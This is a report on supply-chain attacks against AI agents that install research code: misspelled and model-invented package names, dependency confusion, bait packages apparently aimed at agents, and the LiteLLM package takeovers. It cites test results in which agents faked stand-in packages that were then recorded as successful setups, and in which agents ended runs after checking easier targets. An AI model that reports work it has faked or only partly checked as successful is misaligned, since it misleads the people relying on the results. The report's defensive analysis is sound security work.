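# Supply-chain risks when AI agents install and run untrusted research code and models

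## What happens when an agent sets up research code

A program's software supply chain is everything it needs that its developers did not make, including the libraries it builds on, the servers that distribute them, and the tools that turn source code into something a computer can run. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code at one of those points, and it reaches the people who install from there. Research has a supply chain too. Researchers often publish artifacts with a computational paper, such as code, data, trained model weights, or a file describing the software environment. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to fetch and run those artifacts and the outside software they need.

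AI agents, which are language models that read files and run commands on their own to finish a task, now do a good deal of this work. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a challenge with the research site alphaXiv in which participants used coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran one automated workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals.

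As of December 2026, no public reports describe an attack on an agent setting up research code. The evidence for concern comes from attacks on ordinary software developers, who use the same registries and installers, and from experiments with planted packages. How well that evidence applies to agents depends on which steps in a routine reproduction of a paper run someone else's code.

### The agent and what it can reach

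A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, gives the model its task, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and sets which commands need a person's approval. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) defines the harness as the interface between the agent and the computer. Claude Code and Codex are two widely used harnesses.

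An agent's commands run under a user's account. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that if a researcher starts the harness on a personal laptop, the agent has the same access as the researcher, including to secrets and login credentials. On a research machine, that can mean access to keys for paid model services, cloud credentials, the login to a computing cluster and unpublished data. Any program the agent starts normally inherits this access, so once the agent has installed a malicious package, the package's code can read those files directly, whatever the model does next.

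Some access to credentials is hard to avoid. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for agents, includes sample commands that load a local environment file, where keys are usually stored, and pass a Hugging Face token to cloud jobs. Hugging Face told participants that the token needs write permission because the work involves creating repositories under the user's account.

### From clone to result

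Suppose an agent is asked to reproduce the main result of a paper, and it has the paper, a link to its repository and a machine where it can run commands. It begins by cloning the repository, which copies the files from a host such as GitHub but does not ordinarily execute anything. The paper's authors and anyone whose changes they accepted wrote most of these files. The wrong link, however, can lead to a fork, which is a copy that someone else controls.

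Next the agent reads the README, the page of instructions at the top of the repository. This step doesn't run any code either, but a stranger's text now influences the agent's next commands. Users can extend an agent with skills, which are published bundles of instructions and scripts. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *ai-paper-reproduction* (2026) audits a skill built for reproducing papers, which includes a script that automatically extracts commands from the READMEs of outside repositories and runs them. Gen Agent Trust Hub found no validation, no list of permitted commands and no sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach), and rated the skill high risk. The audit covers the skill's design and reports no abuse of it.

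The ICML guide leaves more to the agent's judgement, but Hugging Face does tell agents to read the paper's linked repository, and to download a set-up script and feed it straight into Python. It also tells them to fetch a skill file and clone a repository from a third party's GitHub account to make a poster. Nothing suggests that any of these files is malicious, but using outside files this way has become ordinary enough to appear in official instructions.

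The agent then installs the project's dependencies, the packages it needs to run. A package is a bundle of reusable code, and Python packages are usually installed with a program called pip. Pip reads package names from a file such as `requirements.txt` and looks each one up in an index, which by default is PyPI, a public registry where anyone can publish Python packages. Each package can have its own dependencies, which pip also installs, along with any that those require, so an agent that reads a dozen names may end up with a hundred packages. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites earlier research showing that installing an average package from npm, the JavaScript registry, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

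Installation is the first step at which a stranger's code can run without anyone explicitly calling it. When a Python package is distributed as source, pip builds it by running the package's own build script, traditionally `setup.py`, whereas pip only unpacks wheels, which are prebuilt archives. npm packages can include scripts that run right after installation.

Installing a package from a wheel only delays the point at which its code runs. When a program imports the package, Python executes the package's `__init__.py` file. A package can also install a small configuration file ending in `.pth`, and Python executes certain lines of such files every time it starts, even if no program imports the package. Agents usually import a package soon after installing it, because that is the standard way to check the installation. Bagmar and Saraf used a test prompt with no security hints and told their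 agents to install all dependencies, then verify the setup by importing the main module.

Setting up research code often requires compiling parts of it. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) describes many repositories that rely on components written in C++ or CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. The agent has to build these components or match them exactly to the installed version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Building them means running the project's build scripts, which can do anything the user account running them can do. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a paper, its repository and a fresh virtual machine without graphics drivers. Five of its 51 tasks involved compiling and booting a custom Linux kernel. Installing drivers requires administrator rights, so on such a machine the agent already has those rights when the project's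 own scripts start.

If the experiment needs a trained model, the agent downloads the model's weights (its numerical parameters), which can take up many gigabytes. Some file formats store only arrays of numbers, but others, especially Python's pickle format, can execute code when a program loads the file. Nobody can skim a weights file for malicious code as they might skim a script.

Last, the agent runs the experiment, usually by running the paper authors' own program. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The agents started the authors' own script in 58 of the 73 successful runs and in 160 of the 299 failed runs with a labelled cause. The best reproduction rate was 41% for papers that came with code, data and weights, and 15% for papers without released code. An automated workflow in *Scaling Reproducibility*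 (2026) used the replication materials of 92 studies and succeeded end to end in 87% of them; the failures were due to incomplete materials. An agent that refused to run strangers' code would lose much of its usefulness.

In some fields, agents can rewrite an analysis instead of running the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents rewrite the analyses of 48 social-science papers from a description of the methods, without seeing the original code. Coefficients from the three best agents had the same sign as the published ones more than 85% of the time. This approach avoids running the authors' scripts, but the agents still opened the authors' data files and relied on ordinary libraries.

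### When a step fails

Few reproductions run without errors. The agent runs a command, reads the error, changes something and tries again, and each round can bring in another package or another source. Some harnesses limit the effects of these changes. Repo2Run, one of the two harnesses that Matter studied, works inside a container, a walled-off environment with its own files, and restores an earlier snapshot when a command fails. Restoring a snapshot repairs files but can't retrieve a key that an installation script has already sent elsewhere.

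Matter also built repositories that required a package no agent could legitimately obtain, such as one on a private company server. The agents first tried an ordinary installation. When that failed, they usually wrote a stand-in package themselves, and the harnesses mostly recorded a success. With one model in the SetupX harness, this happened in all 16 runs without a rule against stand-ins and in 15 of 24 runs with such a rule. Writing a stand-in harms the science more than the security. The attempted installation is the greater security risk because it looks for the private package's name in a public registry, where an outsider could have registered it.

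Agents also stop on weak evidence that the setup worked. Of the 181 failures that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent ended the run itself in 102, often after checking a different or easier target than the paper's experiment. Even a check of the right target tests only whether the software works, so a malicious package that also does its advertised job will pass.

### Conditions for a safe installation

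The attacker in Bagmar and Saraf's threat model edits nothing but a project's documentation and configuration files, so that the agent installs the wrong thing. Against this attacker they set three properties that every installed package should have:

- It is *intended*: the name is that of the package the developer actually needs, and not a lookalike.
- It is *authentic*: it comes from a trusted index, and not from a server the attacker controls.
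- It is *safe*, in the narrow sense that the requested version has no known unpatched vulnerability.

In their tests, agents caught wrong names far more reliably than wrong sources. The list leaves out hijacked packages because of the attacker it assumes. When criminals take over a genuine package and publish a poisoned release, the name and registry are both right, and at first no database lists the version as vulnerable. The list also doesn't cover the repository's own scripts or the weights.

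Research code makes all three harder to establish. Matter cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with text and results, did not document their external dependencies. The agent then has to infer each package's name from the import lines, but the two can differ. For example, a program that imports `sklearn` needs the package scikit-learn. The source varies too, since PyTorch builds for particular graphics processors come from PyTorch's own index rather than PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf found that index's address in more than 10,000 `requirements.txt` files on GitHub, by a rough search count that includes forks. A "PyPI only" rule would therefore break ordinary machine-learning work, and an extra index address is a poor warning sign by itself.

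Reproducibility and security conflict over which package versions to install. Research code often gets little maintenance after publication, and its version pins, the lines that fix a dependency at an exact release, record what worked years ago. Ten of the DeployBench tasks use artifacts released between 2011 and 2018 and not updated since 2020. Five of those ten needed compatibility repairs, compared with three of the 41 newer ones. Newer code can also be hard to get running. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), a study of artifacts from the software-engineering conference ICSE, found that 37.5% of those that ran at all did so only after major or critical changes, such as edits to the source code. Keeping a pinned version with a known vulnerability leaves the machine with that vulnerability, but upgrading the package may change the result the agent has to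 reproduce. For a single run on an isolated machine, the old version is probably the better choice, since many such vulnerabilities matter only when an attacker can send data to the program.

### Fewer pauses, more installs

All of this was also true when people typed the commands. Bagmar and Saraf argue that an incidental review kept the risk survivable, because a developer might notice an odd domain or a misspelled name before pressing enter. An agent removes that pause. Bagmar and Saraf also note that developers judge dependencies by reputation and do not review their code, so the pause was probably never a strong defence. Their experiments tested agents, not people, so how much protection is lost without it remains a guess.

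A harness can restore human review by asking for approval of each command. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) places coding systems on six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3 a person still approves individual commands or risky steps, and at level 4 the person sees only the finished outcome. Paper reproduction tends towards level 4. Hugging Face says that users of OpenResearch, an optional harness for the ICML challenge, pick a paper, paste in the instructions and let it work. Even when a harness does ask for approval, Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give in and choose "allow all" sooner or later. They don't measure this, but a single run in Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark takes dozens to hundreds of rounds of tool use, and most people won't read that many approval requests carefully.

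The risk of installing something malicious grows with the number of repositories an agent sets up. If each repository has an independent chance *p* of bringing in something malicious, the chance that at least one of *n* repositories does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 1,000, the chance that all thousand are clean is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is not is about 63%. Both inputs are invented, and the value of *p* is not based on any measured rate for research repositories. At the same *p*, a student who sets up ten repositories by hand faces a chance of about 1%. A thousand is modest for an automated project, given the 4,452 packages in Schwartz and colleagues' study.

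The 63% figure assumes that repositories are compromised independently, but real projects share dependencies. If all the risk in the 1,000 repositories came from one common package, the chance of any compromise would be only 0.1%, but a compromise would affect all 1,000. If the repositories were instead split into ten groups of 100, each with its own shared package, the chance would be about 1%, and one bad package would affect 100 repositories. The expected number of compromised repositories is one in all three cases, but sharing makes the bad outcome rarer and much larger. Timing can have the same effect. If a poisoned release is online for only a few hours, agents that install everything in one afternoon will either miss it or encounter it repeatedly. A team that has run hundreds of reproductions without incident has therefore learned less about its risk than it would have if the runs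 were independent.

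## Misleading package names and dependency confusion

An installer can't tell whether a project needs the package an agent requests, or whether the copy it finds is the one the project's developers intended. An attacker can exploit either weakness without breaking into any system. The attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that someone will request by mistake. In dependency confusion, the attacker instead publishes a package on a public registry under the name of someone else's private package, so the attack works even when the agent requests the correct name.

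### Misspelled names

A typosquat is a package whose name imitates that of a popular one, such as `reqeusts` for `requests`. To test how often people install such packages, Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded 214 of his own to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Each contained a harmless program that reported the installation to his server and warned the user about the mistake. Between early November 2015 and late January 2016, 17,289 machines ran these packages 45,334 times, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. About 43% of the machines installed the packages with administrator rights. Bagmar and Saraf say this count took two weeks, but Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, says the test's two phases lasted roughly two months in total.

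Many people had the wrong package name in mind rather than mistyping the right one. Edge's examples are `urllib2`, which already came with Python, and `scikit`, short for scikit-learn. Tschacher found names like these in the command histories of machines that had run his program, and used some of them successfully in the second phase.

Agents rarely mistype package names, but they copy names from files that people wrote. Bagmar and Saraf found `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar library `tqdm`, in more than 960 `requirements.txt` files on GitHub, and PyPI has a package called `tdqm`. In their tests, agents corrected obvious misspellings in nearly every run, but one installed `tdqm`.

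### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for a model to recommend it again, an attack that researchers call slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of such errors. They gave 16 models coding tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half of the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the samples contained an installation command, so the researchers also prompted each model to list the packages its code needed and those the task would require. They compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named,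 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Only one of the 16 models produced any given name in 81% of cases. Only 13% of the invented names were within two characters of a real Python package's name, so a filter for typosquats would miss most of them.

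Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used the same prompts in April 2026 to test five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, close to the earlier rate for commercial models. DeepSeek, the only one with openly available weights, fell within the same range. The rates were somewhat higher for Python, the main language of machine-learning research (4.4% to 6.0%). The models also invented names about twice as often for tasks based on package descriptions as for Stack Overflow questions. Research code often needs specialised packages that few people ask about on such sites, so its rate may be towards the upper end of these ranges.

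The counting method can change these figures a good deal. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct imports as inventions because the package and import names differed. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

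Small models still do much worse than the large ones Churilov tested. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. These models invented package names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to draw out such names.

So far, people have registered few of the invented names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and a list of them was accidentally public from April to November 2026. In about six months, people registered one of those 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 invented names that were not on the list, or about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, though with only 104 published names the study could have detected only a large one. One of the 25 new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, which may not be malicious, since researchers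 and defenders also reserve names. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests.

Models typically invent 4.5% of the package names they mention, and 1.1% of invented names were registered within six months, usually for unknown reasons. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that about one package mention in 2,000 (0.05%) would point to an invented name that someone had registered. This assumes that models mention the registered names as often as other invented ones, which Churilov's data do not establish.

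Two researchers have shown that people and agents use package names that models invented. Models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`, although Hugging Face's command-line tool comes in the package `huggingface_hub`. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, published an empty package under the invented name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, according to the security company Aikido, and Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the README of a public repository.

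The other case involved agents directly. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen claimed the name `react-codeshift` on npm in January 2026. A model had invented the name, and people had copied it between agent skill files until 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. Some agents were trying to install the package, though Eriksen's version was also harmless.

Agents have one advantage over a person who reads a chatbot's answer, because they usually try the installation themselves. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, observed that current agents mostly add Python and JavaScript packages with commands that look them up in the registry. If nobody has registered an invented name, the command fails and the agent can correct itself, but once an attacker has registered it, the command installs the attacker's package without an error.

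### Packages written to attract agents

An attacker can give a malicious package a plausible name of its own and documentation that makes it look like the right tool for a job, without waiting for anyone to make a mistake. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes one such campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. ReversingLabs researchers counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, nearly all of them on npm.

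The attackers used two layers of packages. A developer or agent would install a bait package, which offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. The installer then automatically fetched the bait package's dependencies, which included many popular packages and a few malicious ones. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and soon updated the bait package to use it. The bait packages stayed online and kept whatever reputation they had built. Early versions of the malware collected files that often hold keys and passwords. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to the machine and copied the source code of whole projects.

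ReversingLabs found two cases in which an AI system used one of the bait packages, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a site where agents post about their work, wrote that the package had a function it needed. On 28 February, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added the package to a cryptocurrency trading agent. The bait package then brought in the malicious one.

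Pezo infers that agents "might have been" the real targets from the large number of packages and from READMEs that boast about how well each one works. The attackers may instead have written the packages with a language model, which tends to produce long, enthusiastic documentation whoever the reader is, and ReversingLabs did find a leftover question from a model in one of the READMEs. Pezo also writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but gives no count of human victims to compare with the two cases. The co-author line shows that Claude worked on the commit, but not whether Claude or the developer picked the package. ReversingLabs also infers from the campaign's servers, targets and methods that Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, was responsible.

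Pezo argues more generally that attackers can test a deception beforehand on the same model an agent uses, which they can't do with the developers they plan to target. This argument doesn't depend on what these attackers intended, and none of the evidence from PromptMink shows that they ran such tests.

### One name on two indexes

An installer that searches more than one package index can install the wrong package even when given the right name. Pip's `--index-url` option replaces PyPI with another index, while `--extra-index-url` adds an index and keeps the existing one.

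Suppose a laboratory keeps version 1.2 of an internal package on a private server, and its README tells users to add that server as an extra index. An outsider then publishes a package with the same name on PyPI as version 9.0. Pip finds both and installs the one with the higher version number (Willison, 2021), treating it as a newer release of the same package. This happens even though both servers work correctly and the project's files give the right package name. Requiring exactly version 1.2 would exclude 9.0 but wouldn't verify who made the file.

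Pip's `--extra-index-url` option applies to the whole installation, so adding a server for one package makes pip search both that server and the default index for every other package. Using rough search counts, Bagmar and Saraf found the option in more than 5,500 README files and 6,900 `requirements.txt` files on GitHub.

Security researcher Alex Birsan made the attack widely known in February 2021. He published packages under the names of companies' internal packages, and the companies' systems installed his. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that he got into 35 technology companies this way, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. He earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same combination of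 an internal name and a higher version number in PHP, so the problem isn't specific to Python.

Birsan first had to learn the names of the internal packages. This can be easier with research code, because a published repository may refer to a package that its authors never released.

In December 2022 an outsider used the same weakness against PyTorch. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are development versions, depended on a package called `torchtriton` that PyTorch kept on its own index. The outsider uploaded a different package to PyPI under that name, and people who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received it. PyTorch says in its public notice that this happened because PyPI "takes precedence" over its own index. In Willison's account, pip instead compares version numbers, but under either rule pip would install the outsider's package if its version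 number were high enough.

The malicious program in the package ran when code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected system details, the user's environment variables, SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines), and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, then sent them out in DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. The stable releases of PyTorch were not affected.

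PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December. Its developers renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and put a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. They also withdrew the affected nightly builds and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader later said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Nobody else could verify this, so anyone whose keys had left the machine still had good reason to replace them.

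Of the documented cases, this one most resembles an agent setting up research code. A user could follow PyTorch's own instructions, use its official index and spell every name correctly, and still get the wrong package. Neither a person nor an agent would have caught the problem by reading the command before running it.

### Whether agents make these attacks worse

Much of the evidence that agents fall for these attacks comes from tests or from harmless packages that researchers planted.

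| Way in | Malicious packages in the wild | What agents are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | Part of more than 1,200 package-confusion attacks over six years, by a count that Spracklen and colleagues cite | Installed some in tests |
| Invented name | At least one, which npm removed; no known victim | Tried to install Eriksen's harmless package |
| Bait package | PromptMink's 60 packages | Used a bait package in two cases that Pezo reports |
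| Same name on two indexes | `torchtriton` | Installed from the wrong source in tests |

Misspelled package names may well be less of a risk for agents than for people. Tschacher's results came from users typing names from memory, whereas an agent usually copies the name or recognises the error. The greater danger for agents is misspellings already in a project's files.

Unlike typing mistakes, invented package names were rare before people had models to ask. A model often invents the same name every time it gets the same prompt, whereas people's typing mistakes vary. Some invented names also recur across models from several companies, so one registration could reach many users. The low registration rate suggests that attackers have made little use of this so far. However, Churilov could count only new registrations, not the installations that followed.

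Dependency confusion is the risk that agents change least. Pip uses the same rules to choose which copy of a package to install, whether an agent or a person runs it. But agents run the command more often, and they are quick to try a public registry when a package is missing, as Matter's experiments with unobtainable packages showed. Both behaviors help an attacker who already knows the name of a private package. No public report describes such an attack on an agent outside a test.

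### Defences against wrong names and sources

The simplest defence is to check that a package exists before adding it to a project. YUL, built by Sharma and colleagues, does this inside the harness. When an agent tries to add a package that isn't in the registry, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent to use a real one. Spracklen and colleagues point out that such a check fails once an attacker registers the name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that judges the package by its name and its details on PyPI. They report that 76% of runs across 300 prompts produced code free of invented names.

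Another approach is to reduce how often models invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, giving a model a list of relevant, real packages along with the task cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Further training can reduce the rate more. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. Its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

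Registries can also stop outsiders from taking risky names. Tschacher suggested generating likely misspellings of popular names and searching server logs for nonexistent packages that people keep requesting. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm puts placeholders where it has removed malware. When Churilov sent the registry and a security company an earlier list of names shared by all five models, their reviews found that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names and 12 of the 18 JavaScript ones. It would be easy to block those 53 but not every invented name, since Spracklen and colleagues alone collected 205,474.

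Namespaces protect against some misspellings. In a registry that uses them, a package's full name begins with its owner's name, and only that owner can publish under it. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, explains that if a user misspells only the second half, no outsider can have registered the result. Four of Churilov's 104 names are harmless because they fall within a namespace that belongs to the developers of Ember, a JavaScript framework. But a namespace shows only that one account controls the name, not that the account belongs to the organisation the name suggests. PromptMink's `@solana-launchpad/sdk` also had a namespace, and a signature from its publisher would also have been valid.

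The most direct remedy for dependency confusion is to let each package come from only one index. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* recommends `--index-url` over `--extra-index-url` where the installer allows it. That index must then also supply the project's public packages, so a laboratory would need a server that forwards requests for those packages but never searches public indexes for private names. A server that merges the two sources without this restriction would bring the problem back. Some newer installers let a project assign each package to an index, which suits machine-learning code better because PyTorch can come from its own index and everything else from PyPI. Publishing a placeholder under the private name, as PyTorch did, also keeps outsiders from taking it but makes the name public.

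A rule about package indexes works only if the project can't override it. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's test scenarios, the project's Makefile, a file of build commands, pointed pip to a different configuration file, which set a different index. An agent that ran the project's build command would have lost the rule's protection without changing any settings itself.

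## Genuine packages taken over by attackers

Checking a package's name and fixing the index it comes from help only if the file under that name is the one its developers meant to publish. In a package takeover, an attacker publishes a malicious version of a genuine package through the project's own account or release process, and installers treat it as an ordinary update. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers two such takeovers from March 2026. Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages that attackers still have to get someone to install, whereas a package that is taken over already has users, many of whom fetch each new version automatically.

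A developer, or more often an automated workflow, builds a package from source code and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI with a credential. PyPI checks the credential but not whether the file matches the project's public code. An attacker can therefore publish a malicious version by stealing a publishing token, a string of characters that lets a program upload without a password. PyPI's tokens work until someone revokes them, so a thief can wait before using one. Other attackers take over a maintainer's account and change the source code, or alter the project's release workflow so that it builds and publishes the malicious version.

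### LiteLLM and the stolen token

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface, so it suits research code that compares models. People and automated systems install it about 15 to 20 million times a week.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM back to Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically on their continuous integration (CI) servers, which test and build each new version of their software. On 19 March 2026, someone with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, the ready-made step that runs the scanner inside a project's workflow. Because tags can be moved to different code, projects that requested the same version as before now ran the attacker's code, which collected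 credentials from the build server.

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner as part of its security checks. PyPI says that the malicious scanner exposed an API token, and that LiteLLM releases containing malware followed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the attack originated with Trivy.

On 24 March the attacker uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version was in the project's public GitHub repository, so an agent that read the source code there before installing would have found nothing wrong.

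Both versions collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. The malware encrypted this data and sent it to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's. It also set itself up to fetch and run more programs later. Where it found credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it could spread through the cluster.

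In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program imported the proxy server module, so many users of the library never triggered it. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file that ran the malware whenever Python started. Because pip's own Python process is already running when this file arrives, the malware would normally run the next time Python starts, which an agent's usual import check triggers within seconds. PyPI says, less precisely, that the malware ran on installation.

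### A faulty program gives itself away

An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch discovered the malware because it crashed a laptop. The engineer was using Cursor, an AI code editor that can start tool servers, small programs that give its language model extra functions. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that one of the company's own tool servers depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. At 10:58, Cursor started this server automatically, and the server's launcher downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8, which had been on PyPI for six minutes.

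The attacker had made a programming mistake. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the `.pth` file again and started another, until about 11,000 processes had overwhelmed the machine. The engineer forced the machine to shut down at 11:09. Without the attacker's mistake, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, which began at 11:13. Claude first said that the suspicious commands came from ordinary developer tools, including itself, and were not malware. The engineer doubted this and kept asking. At 11:40 Claude found the malicious file, and it later confirmed the finding by downloading a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container. The engineer then emailed PyPI's security team. Claude did most of the technical work, but the investigation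 would have ended if the engineer had accepted its first diagnosis. Later that day, the engineer reopened Cursor, which triggered the malicious package again.

### Forty minutes or several hours

PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the first upload and quarantined the project 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Quarantine stops new downloads while administrators investigate. PyPI gives the total exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes, and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in that time.

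FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* instead puts the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload, and LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. Both figures conflict with FutureSearch's own log, which shows that the engineer's fresh copy came from PyPI at 11:58. That download was 1 hour and 19 minutes after the first upload, which matches PyPI's time for the first report. On PyPI's timeline, the quarantine would then have come at about 13:11. Neither FutureSearch nor LiteLLM explains the earlier time.

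Accounts that give several hours refer to a different period. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by 16:00. It still makes sense for victims to check the wider range, because a company's package cache could have kept serving copies after the quarantine.

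FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads, fewer than half of PyPI's total. Both counts can be right, because FutureSearch looked only at the first 46 minutes.

PyPI also used its count to estimate what share of installations accept whatever version is newest. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, averaged over the week. During the attack, the malicious versions were installed about 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or 780 times a minute. That is 46% of the normal rate, and PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50%. This estimate may be somewhat high, because the attack took place during European working hours on a Tuesday, when total downloads probably exceed the weekly average. It also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

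FutureSearch approached the question from the other side and examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed at least one of the malicious versions:

| Version rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, but set too high | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum version below the malicious ones | 74 | No |
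| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

This share is much higher than PyPI's because it counts packages rather than installations. A company can install a package with a loose rule and still get a safe version of LiteLLM if the company's lockfile specifies one. But a library's lockfile protects only its developers' builds, and anyone who installs the library without a lockfile of their own gets the newest version of LiteLLM that the library's rules allow. So an agent setting up a repository can install a malicious LiteLLM through a library the repository uses, even if the repository never mentions LiteLLM. FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies, so the full number of packages that could have brought in LiteLLM, directly or through another package, is larger.

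The damage is harder to measure. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is over three times PyPI's download count, so it probably includes other parts of the campaign or pipelines that were only at risk. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from some affected organisations had appeared online.

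### One theft pays for the next

According to Datadog, the attackers moved from project to project using the credentials they had just stolen. Between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, they released a worm on npm that used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of dozens of packages. They also took over tools from Checkmarx, another security company. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, they published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Both versions ran the attackers' code when imported.

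The Telnyx versions stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's, even though PyPI had an automated quarantine system. That system gives more weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine came nearly two hours later.

Investigators later linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to it, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

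### LiteLLM's second takeover

In October 2026 an attacker took over LiteLLM again, this time through its official release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May, a LiteLLM developer had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

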